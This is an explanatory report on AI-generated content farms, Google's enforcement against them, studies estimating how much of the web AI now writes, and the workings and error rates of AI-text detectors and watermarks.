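Brown Brothers Media, run by three Australian-based brothers, bought working publications instead of abandoned ones. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company acquired sites known for subjects like space travel, parenting and business, and filled them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. Former insiders said it dismissed a large share of its writers in 2024. In 2025 the company boasted of more than 50 million page views a month, which outsiders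 can't easily verify. At a cent a view, that would bring in $500,000 a month, while 10,000 articles at 5 cents each would cost $500.

One of the company's purchases was *Space Daily*, a space news site. Tangermann (2026) reported in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that the company made up an engineer with a career at NASA and published articles under her name. The site already had standing with Google because of its past, and the engineer's supposed career gave readers a reason to trust the articles.

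Two of Google's three 2024 policies, those on expired domains and site reputation, don't fit Brown Brothers' business very well. The domains hadn't expired, and Brown Brothers owned the sites rather than publishing on someone else's. Only the third policy, on scaled content abuse, clearly covers a publisher who buys an active newspaper or magazine and replaces its journalists with an AI model.

### What enforcement achieved

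Google expected its March 2024 changes and its earlier efforts together to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%, according to a statement quoted in Wordtracker's *Google is rolling out the March 2024 core and spam updates*. On 26 April, after the rollout had ended, Google put the reduction at 45%. That figure includes the effect of the earlier changes, so it doesn't show what the March update did by itself. Google didn't explain how it measured low quality, and nobody outside the company could repeat the calculation.

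Google enforces its spam policies in two ways. Its machine-learning system, SpamBrain, demotes sites without telling their owners, and Google announces an update whenever it improves the system. Google's staff also impose manual penalties, and the owner gets a notice and can appeal. SE Ranking's *Google's March 2024 Core Update and New Spam Policies* reported that penalties had begun while the March update was still under way.

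A manual penalty can now do more damage than a lost ranking. Google's publisher rules bar its advertisements from pages that break its spam policies, so a penalised site can lose its AdSense income as well as its visitors. Since December 2024 Google has also refused advertisements that lead to sites it has manually removed from search, so their owners can no longer replace lost visitors by buying them through Google. In the inequality, a demotion reduces only the number of visits, and a 5-cent article can still make a profit with fewer visits. A full penalty also reduces what each visit earns. The owner can still use another advertising company or buy visitors from Facebook.

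The best independent evidence on the results of Google's enforcement is the French audience figures, which show little effect before late 2026. Google ran a spam update from late August to late September 2025. The AI sites Médiamétrie tracked had 14.6 million visitors in August, 15.1 million in September and 15.7 million in October. By April 2026 they had 23 million, nearly 40% of the French population.

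The list had changed somewhat by then and included sites recommended by Microsoft's MSN portal as well as by Discover. It includes only sites that had succeeded, so it can't show how many others Google had stopped. Google told Press Gazette in July 2025 that it kept "the vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. That may well be true, since only 251 of the 8,900 sites Next had found by December had ever reached Discover's top 1,000, but those 251 sites reached a quarter of the population.

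Google's share of these sites' traffic fell from 77% to just over 60% between the two reports, while the share from Meta, which owns Facebook, rose from 10% to 17%. This looks like the displacement that followed Panda. But the sites' total audience grew so much that Google probably still sent them more visitors than before.

Google seems to have become stricter in the second half of 2026. In July, Montti (2026) suggested in *Google May Be Penalizing AI-Generated Content As Thin Content* that Google was applying its older penalty for thin content more widely, and might be using it against AI text. Thin content is Google's term for pages with little original or useful material. If Montti is right, Google can penalise a site for what is on its pages without having to show why the owner published them.

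In September, reporters at the news site Futurism asked Google about Brown Brothers Media, whose articles often filled the top of the "For You" page in Google News. Google gave them a generic comment and took no lasting action that they could see. That appeared to change after they published their investigation. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, by the end of the month. Its sites had been highly visible in Google's products for months, which suggests that publicity, rather than Google's detection systems, led Google to act.

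On the night of 3 November 2026, Google removed nine large AI-generated news sites from Discover in France. The details come from Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), which summarises reporting by Next. AI agents produced the summary, and Le Fil IA says no human read it before publication. The nine sites had supplied about 2% of the articles Discover showed in France, according to 1492.vision, which tracks the feed. In an email to one of the publishers, Google cited scaled content abuse and cloaking, and called the violations repeated or flagrant.

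Seven of the nine had the name of an established publication. Three were the sites of the publishing group Reworld Media's magazines *Pleine Vie*, *Modes & Travaux* and *Marie France*. The other four were sections of the newspaper sites *Ouest-France* and *20 Minutes*, run by the subcontractor SICESI. Although the articles cost almost nothing, a penalty is serious for these publishers because they can't replace a magazine's name by registering another domain. They have to rework their content thoroughly before they can ask Google to reconsider. Other AI sites can compete for the places they left in Discover, much as eHow gained traffic when the first version of Panda demoted its rivals.

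## How much of the web AI now writes, and who sees it

To measure how much of the web AI writes, researchers run a sample of web pages through a detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a language model produced the text. They sample pages regardless of who wrote them, because a list of AI content farms doesn't show AI's share of the whole web. The estimates from four studies published in 2026 fall between 10% and 50%.

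Estimates of how much of the web AI writes disagree mostly because some cover every page now on the web (the stock), including pages from long before ChatGPT, while others cover only the pages that appear in a given period (the flow).

### Four measurements

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that 23.6% of all pages in the August 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained text that AI had generated or edited. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. It included pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. A simple random sample would have included very few of the best-connected sites, so the researchers sorted the sites in each snapshot into six tiers by PageRank and sampled every tier.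 They then weighted the results to match the whole archive and corrected for the detectors' errors.

The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. The non-English figure is the least certain because the main detector caught only 36% of the non-English AI texts in a test. Other reasonable versions of the researchers' model gave estimates between 13% and 18%.

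*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, also used Common Crawl but covered only English pages. The researchers ran 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots through the free version of Pangram, one of the two detectors in the larger study. Pangram flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026, and 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew's notes on its method, so the 35% comes from at most 1,500 pages. Dated pages are also probably more often news and blog posts than undated ones.

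In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), Graphite, a marketing agency that sells SEO advice, measured the share of new articles written mainly by AI. Its researchers ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, and averaged the results. The share was 36% a year after ChatGPT's launch, 49.6% in early 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026, so it hardly changed over the last year.

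*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that by mid-2025 about 35% of the web pages it sampled were AI-generated or AI-assisted. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, the study sampled pages that the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages, had saved for the first time. It took at most one page per site and tested the longest English paragraph on each. The paper describes the sample as newly published websites, but the archive may first save a page long after its publication, so some were probably older.

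| Study | Pages counted | What counts as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language, August 2026 | Generated or edited by AI | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by AI | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | Written or substantially edited by AI | 35% |
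| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mainly AI | 49.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted by AI | about 35% |

Some of the differences come from the periods covered. Graphite's 49.9% describes articles from a single quarter, while Pew's 35% covers everything since November 2022, including 2023, when AI articles were rarer. If publishers put out a steady number of articles, Graphite's shares average roughly 40% over Pew's period, fairly close to Pew's figure.

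Taking one page per site also lowers the measured AI share. In the Internet Archive sample, a farm with 10,000 AI articles counts once, the same as a hairdresser's five-page site, while in Graphite's sample it counts in proportion to its output.

All four studies used some version of Pangram, so they may share its errors. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had used a different detector.

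### Correcting for detector errors

Detectors make two kinds of error. Their sensitivity is the share of AI texts they catch, and their false positive rate is the share of human texts they wrongly flag. The share of pages that a detector flags combines both:

share flagged = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

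In the tests by Visokay and colleagues, the free Pangram detector caught 72% of AI texts in a standard English collection. It also flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text on the web to find. Suppose it flags 200 out of 1,000 English pages. The true share is then

(0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045) = 23%

About 230 of the pages contain AI text. The detector caught 165 of them and missed 65, and it also flagged 35 human-written pages. At these error rates, an uncorrected count is too high when less than about 14% of pages contain AI text and too low above that, so uncorrected counts understate growth in AI text.

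The estimated share depends heavily on the detector's sensitivity. The researchers left one test collection out when measuring Pangram's sensitivity, because its developers had trained the detector on texts from that collection. Including it would have raised the measured sensitivity to about 90%, and the same 200 flags would then imply a true share of only 18%. The researchers' full model also estimates separate false positive rates for different kinds of page, which matters because the detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages.

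Correcting for detector errors explains little of the widest gap between the studies, from Pew's 10% to the 32.8% that the larger study found for English pages a month later. At Pew's setting, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also caught 72% of AI text at that setting, the correction would raise Pew's 10% to 13%.

Page length probably matters more, because Pew set no minimum and so counted login pages and lists of links, which contain little text to flag. Only 58% of the pages in Common Crawl had enough text for the larger study. If none of the others contained AI text, its 32.8% would fall to about 19% of all English pages. Visokay and colleagues calculated that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages. Pew's 10% is below that range, not within it as they wrote, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

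### Faster growth in the stock, a level flow

According to Visokay and colleagues, AI's share of existing web text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. Yet Graphite found that AI's share of new articles had stopped rising by early 2025.

Both can be true, because a level flow can still raise the stock:

yearly growth of the stock's AI share = share of the stock that is new each year × (AI share of new pages − AI share of the stock)

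If half of new pages are AI-generated but only a tenth of all existing pages are, each year's new pages raise the overall share. That growth should slow as the overall share approaches the share among new pages, but the measured growth sped up.

The comparison is fairer for English pages, because Graphite studied only English articles. In the earlier period, Graphite's estimate of the AI share of new articles averaged very roughly 35%, and the AI share of the stock of English pages averaged about 9%. In the later period, the two averages were about 50% and 24%. The difference was 26 points both times, so the AI share of the stock should have risen at the same rate in both periods if new pages arrived at a steady rate, but its growth increased from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year.

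Most likely, AI has spread to pages that Graphite doesn't count. Its sample contains only articles and list articles, while the stock also includes shop pages and descriptions of services. Owners can also rewrite old pages with AI, which raises the AI share of the stock without adding new articles. Pages may also be appearing or disappearing faster than before.

Measurement error could also explain part of the acceleration. Visokay and colleagues assumed that their detectors' error rates changed only once, after 2021. When they let the false positive rate vary between snapshots in a small trial, more false positives accounted for the late rise in flags, and the estimated share of AI text fell towards the end, finishing between 9% and 22%. They couldn't tell from their data which assumption was right, so the recent speed of the increase is much less certain than the fact that AI text has increased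 since 2022.

### The forecast of 90% by 2026

Europol, the European Union's police agency, published an estimate in 2022 that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026, according to thenote.app's summary of Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). "Content" could include images and video, which none of the four studies measured. For text, the forecast was far too high. Even among new English articles, where AI is most common, the share is about half. If the AI share of the stock kept growing by 8.1 points a year, it would reach 90% in late 2034, but that could happen only if the AI share of new pages also rose above 90%.

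*AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) reported Graphite's results and concluded that the feared takeover hadn't happened, "at least not yet". That conclusion is reasonable for articles, but the AI share of the whole web was still rising.

For AI to write 90% of pages, publishers would have to put out nine AI pages for every human one. The cost of an article has fallen about 300-fold since Demand Media paid $15 for one, but publishers put out only about as many AI articles as human ones. Perhaps cost was never the main limit on how much many of them published.

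### What AI text has changed about the web's writing

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about AI text. They measured some property of the sampled pages each month and checked whether it rose or fell with the amount of AI text. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship in which the two rise and fall together, −1 means a perfect linear relationship in which one rises as the other falls, and 0 means no linear relationship.

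| Expected change | Correlation with the amount of AI text | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Pages become more alike in meaning | 0.47 | Yes |
| Tone becomes more positive | 0.56 | Yes |
| False statements become more common | −0.19 | No |
| Links to other sites become rarer | 0.12 | No |
| Text becomes more repetitive | 0.02 | No |
| Writing styles become more alike | 0.24 | No |

To compare meaning, the researchers used a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. On a scale where identical texts score 1, AI pages scored 0.070 on average when compared with one another, and other pages scored 0.053. The AI pages' score was 33% higher, but both scores are very low, so most AI pages still had little in common. The difference may also come from the pages' subjects. If businesses use AI mainly for product descriptions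 and advice articles, those pages would resemble one another whoever wrote them. They would also be cheerful, which could explain much of why AI pages scored 107% higher for positive tone.

The accuracy result is reassuring but weak. A language model extracted factual claims from the pages, and 50 people each checked the claims from five pages. That is at most 250 pages over nearly three years, or fewer than eight a month, so a moderate rise in errors could easily have gone unnoticed.

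The finding on style is also weaker than it seems. In a survey by the same researchers, 83% of respondents agreed that distinct writing styles were disappearing. The researchers tested this by counting how many three-letter sequences pages shared, a poor measure of an author's voice.

Counts of particular writing habits do show a change. Bestvater and colleagues compared pages from 2026 with pages from 2023, using only those dated after ChatGPT's launch. Em dashes were about twice as frequent, commas before the "and" in a list were up 63%, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled, though they were still rare. Use of a group of words that AI models favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", had roughly doubled by early 2024 and then levelled off, while em dashes hardly increased until 2025. The difference in timing may be because newer models have different habits from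 older ones, or because people started deleting the words that gave them away. Some writers have probably also picked up these habits from reading AI text.

### Where readers come across AI text

Most AI text is on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimated that in August 2026, 27.5% of pages in the least-connected tier contained AI text, compared with 11.6% in the best-connected tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The two least-connected tiers accounted for 78.8% of the growth in AI text since December 2021, only slightly more than their 70.5% share of all pages.

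Most sites in those tiers are not content farms. The researchers' examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. If a salon uses a chatbot to describe its haircuts, that text still adds to the AI share of the web.

PageRank gives a rough idea of what readers see, because it measures how often Brin and Page's random surfer would visit each page. The best-connected tier has about 4% of the pages but 30% of the PageRank. Weighting the tiers by PageRank instead of page count lowers the AI share from about 24% to between 16% and 21%. Real people don't follow links at random, so data on search results are more useful.

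Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. It classified 14% of the articles as AI-generated, but only 7% of those ranked first. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI articles. Because AI articles were rare in these results, the false positives inflated the estimates considerably, and correcting for both errors lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%.

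Google also shows articles from before ChatGPT, so these results are better compared with the whole stock of English web text than with new articles, 50% of which are AI-generated. Judging by its growth rate, that stock was about 20% AI text in June 2025, so AI text was roughly half as common in Google's results as on the English web.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used one method to measure both the web and search results. It classified whole sites by running 15 pages from each through Binoculars, a detector unconnected with Pangram, and wrongly labelled only 0.12% of human-written sites in tests. AI had written most of the text on 20.9% of the Common Crawl sites sampled from January to July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan also sent Bing 10,000 how-to questions of the kind that eHow used to answer. Of the sites in the results that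 could be classified, 13.6% were mostly AI-written. The Bing figure is lower partly because the data are a year older.

Although AI text made up a small share of the results, about two thirds of the questions brought up at least one mostly AI-written site in the top 20. All these figures are lower bounds, because the detector often misses text from the newest models.

Chatbots cite AI text about as often as Google ranks it, or slightly more. Graphite classified 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity as AI-generated, or about 14% after correction. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined the sources cited by several AI search tools and found that about 16% were AI-generated. The share for Microsoft's Copilot was 27.8%. The 35 sites with the most AI-generated citations accounted for only a quarter of these citations, so blocking a few large farms would leave most of them in place.

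A language model that answers from AI-written pages may repeat what earlier models wrote. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) describes an experiment in which Graphite asked models questions such as which restaurant in San Francisco is best. Graphite turned the answers into articles, gave those to the models as sources, and asked again. The recommendations became more and more alike. But this was a simulation, and Graphite sells advice on visibility in AI search. Most of the sources that chatbots cite are still written by humans.

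### Whether filtering explains the gap

AI text is rarer in Google's results than on the web, but that doesn't prove that Google detects it and ranks it lower. Most AI text is on poorly linked sites, which PageRank would have ranked low in 1998, whoever wrote their pages. AI articles are also newer, so they've had less time to attract links.

Graphite tried to make a fairer comparison by choosing one AI article and one human article that ranked for the same search term. The human article tended to rank higher, and the difference was too consistent to be chance. Differences between search terms can't explain this, but the human article may have been older or on a better-known site.

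Changes over time are better evidence. An earlier study, Graphite's *AI Content & Search*, found that 12% of results contained mostly AI text. The later study dates that work to May 2024 and puts the share at 14% in June 2025. Over those 13 months, the AI share of the stock of English web text rose from about 11% to about 20%. If Google's results had followed the web, their AI share would have nearly doubled. Graphite changed detectors between the studies, so the small increase could be misleading. Still, the trend suggests that something in Google's ranking was holding AI text back, perhaps a spam filter or the usual preference for established sites.

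AI's share of search results also varies by subject. In the earlier study, purely AI-generated pages made up 8% of results for commerce but only about 3% overall. As with product reviews, cheaply produced content was more common where a visit was worth more. Search results don't include Google Discover, where AI news sites were reaching a large part of the French population.

Graphite suggests that the AI share of new articles levelled off because publishers found that AI articles did badly in search. But AI articles are so cheap that publishers would give up on them only if poor rankings left most of the articles with almost no readers. The share may instead have levelled off because publishers who wanted to switch to AI had done so by 2025. Graphite had earlier dated the plateau to May 2024, two months after Google introduced its rule against scaled content abuse, which would fit the rule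 having deterred publishers. But in the newer study, which used three detectors instead of one, the share kept rising after that date. It was 36% in late 2023, 48% in late 2024 and 49.6% in early 2025.

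## Detecting AI text, from single pages to networks of sites

Researchers estimating how much of the web is AI-generated can correct for their detector's errors without knowing which pages it misjudged, but a search engine that demotes a page because AI wrote it has to be right about that page. Detectors have become very good at judging ordinary English articles, but they do much worse on short texts, less common languages, reworded text, and text from new models.

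### How detectors work

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and usually choosing one of the likelier ones. The simplest detectors run a model over a finished text and calculate how improbable its tokens were on average:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × sum of log P(token, given the tokens before it)

Here n is the number of tokens. Ntoulas and colleagues scored three-word sequences in much the same way in 2006, but a language model uses the whole preceding passage. AI text tends to score low because it consists of likely words.

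Detectors can also mistake human writing for AI text when its wording is predictable. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a test of seven detectors, one of which flagged nearly 98% of the essays Chinese students had written for an English exam. The detectors rarely flagged texts by native speakers, a difference the researchers attributed to the students' simpler and more predictable vocabulary. However, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) mentions a Czech replication that found no systematic effect.

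Binoculars, the detector that He and Govindan used, adjusts for how predictable a text could have been. It uses two closely related models and divides the text's log-perplexity by a second number, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so it affects the ratio less than it affects log-perplexity alone. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the text. He and Govindan used 0.902 as a dividing line for single pages, and the median page on sites they made with an AI website builder in 2025 scored 0.86. Binoculars needs no training examples of AI text, but it can misclassify text that its models have memorised as AI writing, and it led He and Govindan's system to label a site that hosts the Bible as AI-written.

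Pangram is a trained classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled examples. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes how Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching AI texts. They also keep adding examples of the kinds of text that are hardest for the network to classify.

The matching matters because a classifier will use any difference between the two groups. Ozaman trained one on Kazakh text in which the median length was 153 words for AI passages and 175 for human ones. At its default setting, it wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages and 24.4% of those cut to 50 words, probably in part because it had learned to associate short texts with AI.

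General-purpose models can now detect AI text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, showed texts to 72 models and asked whether a person or an AI had written them. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55% accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94%. These models can also quote the passages that led to a verdict, which would give a wrongly accused writer specific evidence to dispute.

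The company that runs a model can watermark its text as the model generates it, so that the text can be identified later. In one well-known design, a secret formula uses the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model chooses green tokens more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone who has the formula can count the green tokens. If each list holds half the vocabulary, 200 tokens of human text will contain about 100 green ones, while a watermarked text of the same length might contain 150. Only about one in 500 human texts of that length will contain more than 120.

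SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google uses in Gemini, also hides its watermark in the choice of words. The model draws several candidate tokens from its usual probabilities, then picks one through a knockout tournament decided by scores from a secret formula. Text from Gemini therefore has a higher average score than other text.

A watermark's false positive rate can be calculated in advance and depends much less on a writer's style. But as Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), watermarks can prevent misuse only if every major AI company applies them, because a spammer can otherwise choose a model without one. Content farms can also run openly available models on their own computers.

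### Error rates by language and kind of text

Companies that sell detectors report almost perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists claims of 99.98% accuracy on AI text for Pangram and 99.76% average accuracy for GPTZero. Outside tests support some of these claims for English, but not for every language.

| Study | Texts | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts caught |
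|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 24 public collections (human texts in English) | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 97% |
| Desai and colleagues | The same | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 97% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages from before 2022; test collections of AI text | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 | About 87% in English, 71% in other languages |
| Visokay and colleagues | English pages from before 2022; a test collection of AI text | Free Pangram | 4.5% | 72% |
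| Ozaman | Kazakh passages | TMR RoBERTa (free, trained on English) | 81.4% | 52% |
| Ozaman | Kazakh passages | Ozaman's own, trained on Kazakh | 0.9% | 85% |

The 87% is derived from Visokay and colleagues' figures for the overlap between the two Pangram detectors' misses, and it applies to a collection of text written mostly by older models. One of Desai's co-authors works at Pangram Labs, but the study's main finding, that general-purpose models now match Pangram, does little to help the company.

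A detector that makes no errors in a small test may still make some in wider use. *Synthetic Sources?* tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, and both classified all of them correctly. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would pass a test of 200 human texts about one time in eight. Finding no errors in 9,687 texts is much stronger evidence and suggests an error rate below about 0.03% for texts of that kind.

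Web pages can be harder to classify than the texts in test collections. Visokay and colleagues set the free Pangram detector to flag only 1% of human text in a test collection, but it wrongly flagged more than 4% of old web pages. These errors were concentrated on particular sites, probably because the sites' templates triggered them.

Ozaman tested five free detectors, all trained on English, on Kazakh passages that were online before ChatGPT. One flagged no passages at all, human or AI. When Ozaman adjusted all five to flag about 1% of human passages, none caught more than 1.3% of the AI ones, so their scores were almost useless. Ozaman's own detector did far better, although it caught only 61% of passages from two models built for Kazakh, and Ozaman chose the detector's settings after seeing test results. In a fresh sample of 52 human passages, only 33 were sound, and five read like machine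 translation. A content farm can translate its articles for almost nothing, so better English detectors could push AI text into languages like Kazakh.

*DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 detectors in eight widely used languages on six kinds of text, including SEO articles. Detectors scored higher if they caught more AI text and falsely flagged less human text. Binoculars scored 76%, but only 60% when the researchers limited its false positive rate to 1%. One of the best trained classifiers performed about equally well on every kind of text, and its score rose from 96% on passages of 64 tokens to almost 100% at 512. Trained classifiers should therefore be more reliable on a typical how-to article than on a two-sentence product description.

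Text that a person wrote and an AI polished is the hardest to classify. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified 81% of texts in which AI had written or polished a person's ideas, compared with 96.5% of fully AI-written ones. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero wrongly labelled very few essays from before ChatGPT as AI-written, but many more when a "mixed" label also counted as AI. A search engine that tried to catch AI-polished text would therefore wrongly flag more human-written text.

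### How a low false positive rate still flags many pages

Suppose a search engine checks a million pages on university and government sites, where about 6% of pages contain AI text. Its detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text.

- Of the 60,000 pages with AI text, it flags 54,000.
- Of the 940,000 human pages, it flags 9,400.

About 15% of the flagged pages are therefore human-written, even though the detector classifies 99% of human pages correctly. If half the pages contained AI text, only about 1% of the flags would be wrong. The same flag is much weaker evidence on a university's site than on a site already suspected of being a content farm.

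A false positive rate of 0.01%, close to what Pangram 4 achieved on old web pages, would cut the 9,400 errors to 94. But each Common Crawl snapshot contains an average of 1.6 billion pages with enough text to test. If three quarters of them are human-written, a detector with that rate would still wrongly flag about 120,000 pages per snapshot.

A single flag can be serious for an individual writer. Visokay and colleagues write that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI.

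### Whether detection must fail as AI writing improves

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection gets harder as models write more like people, and derived an upper limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text, which is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that an AI text does. TV is 0 if people and the model produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

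The texts that a detector flags form one such set, so

sensitivity ≤ false positive rate + TV

If TV is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of AI texts. Averaging the highest possible sensitivity over all false positive rates gives the researchers' bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text, so a detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.1, the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.595.

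Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the mathematics but replied that it describes a detector with only one text to judge. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time looks fair after one toss and clearly biased after a few thousand. In the same way, the distance between human and AI writing grows when a detector judges n texts from one source together:

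TV for n texts ≈ 1 − e^(−nC)

C is a constant that is above zero whenever human and AI writing differ at all, so the distance approaches 1 as n grows. The number of texts needed to reach a given AUROC is at least proportional to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

where TV is the distance for a single text. If better models halve that distance, a detector needs about four times as many texts.

The reply doesn't help a teacher who has one essay to mark. It also assumes that either a person wrote all the texts or a machine did, so it doesn't fit a site that publishes both. But it fits many content farms well, because they publish thousands of articles. The formulas above are for independent texts, but Chakraborty and colleagues also derived a version for texts that aren't independent.

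Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, found that a classifier trained on the right kind of text could separate human from AI writing almost perfectly, even from a single sentence. They also showed that accuracy on an equal mix of the two can't exceed (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). An accuracy of 99% therefore implies a TV of at least 0.98, at least for the scientific abstracts and models they tested. Human and AI writing are still far enough apart that this bound hasn't been the main obstacle so far, but both keep changing after a developer has trained a detector.

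### Reworded text and new models

Rewording weakens every kind of detector. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, it cut the detection rate for watermarked passages from 99.3% to 9.7%, and most of the reworded passages still read well. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the two best classifiers scored almost 100% on text like their training data, but 77% and 73% on reworded text. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram caught 96% of ordinary AI abstracts but only 27% of those reworded to evade it. Having a model reword an article costs a publisher about as much as having it write one, so a 5-cent article is still cheap after rewording.

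Detectors can miss text from new models even when nobody is trying to evade detection. After GPT-5.4 came out, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram recognised only 34% of GPT-5.4's texts as AI-written or AI-assisted, though it was nearly perfect on older models.

Binoculars needs no training on AI text, but it coped worse with new models than Pangram, a trained classifier. In September 2026, Wix overhauled its AI website builder. He and Govindan made 67 sites with it, and their system, DeGenTWeb, which relies on Binoculars, didn't recognise any of them as AI-written. The median page scored 0.97, much like human text. DeGenTWeb also missed every site they made with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Pangram identified all 67 Wix sites. A trained classifier can fall behind when a new model appears, but its developers can retrain it.

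Human writing changes too. Ren and colleagues trained an older statistical method on abstracts from 2010, and it estimated that AI had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, though the true share was close to zero. Retraining a detector on recent human text would help, but it has been hard since 2022 to verify that a text was written by a human.

Ren and colleagues argue that developers are at a disadvantage because they have to release a detector before others try to beat it, and anyone with access can keep revising a text until it passes. They propose test-time adaptation, which means retraining the detector on the texts being checked. Using texts known to be human and an unlabelled batch to check, a new classifier learns to accept all the known human texts while rejecting as much of the batch as possible. Human texts in the batch resemble the known ones, so the classifier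 accepts them too, and most of what it rejects is AI text. This method caught 93.3% of the reworded abstracts, compared with 27% for Pangram.

The method works because texts from the same model resemble one another. Ren and colleagues mention two professors who asked their students to admit to using AI. An unusually large share of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize". Dozens of such replies suggest that a chatbot wrote many of the apologies, though a single one would prove nothing.

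### Judging whole sites

DeGenTWeb applies the same reasoning to websites. It classifies a site in four steps:

1. It extracts the main text of the site's pages and discards pages that have fewer than 200 tokens, don't contain ordinary prose, or mostly repeat other pages on the site.
2. It runs Binoculars on 15 of the remaining pages.
3. It summarises the 15 scores as nine numbers, the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile.
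4. A simple classifier, trained on sites of known origin, uses those nine numbers to decide whether AI wrote most of the site.

In tests, DeGenTWeb missed 15.2% of AI-written sites when it used one page per site and 1.5% when it used 15, the kind of improvement Chakraborty and colleagues predicted. Discarding unsuitable pages cut the share of human-written sites it wrongly labelled as AI-written from 1.7% to 0.12%.

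Only about 9% of the sites that He and Govindan sampled from Common Crawl had 15 suitable pages. That excludes many small businesses, but a content farm usually has enough. The failure on the new Wix sites is a more serious limitation. Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem describes the best possible detector, but extra pages don't help much if the detector in use gives AI and human text similar scores.

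Sampling also saves money. Classifying 100,000 sites with Binoculars cost about $300. He and Govindan estimated that Pangram would cost over $100,000, or about 7 cents a page. Desai and colleagues give prices that work out to 38 cents a document for Pangram and 3 cents for GPT-6.1 Sol. At 7 cents a page, checking 15 of a farm's 20,000 articles would cost about a dollar, while checking all of them would cost $1,400, more than the $1,000 needed to generate them at 5 cents each.

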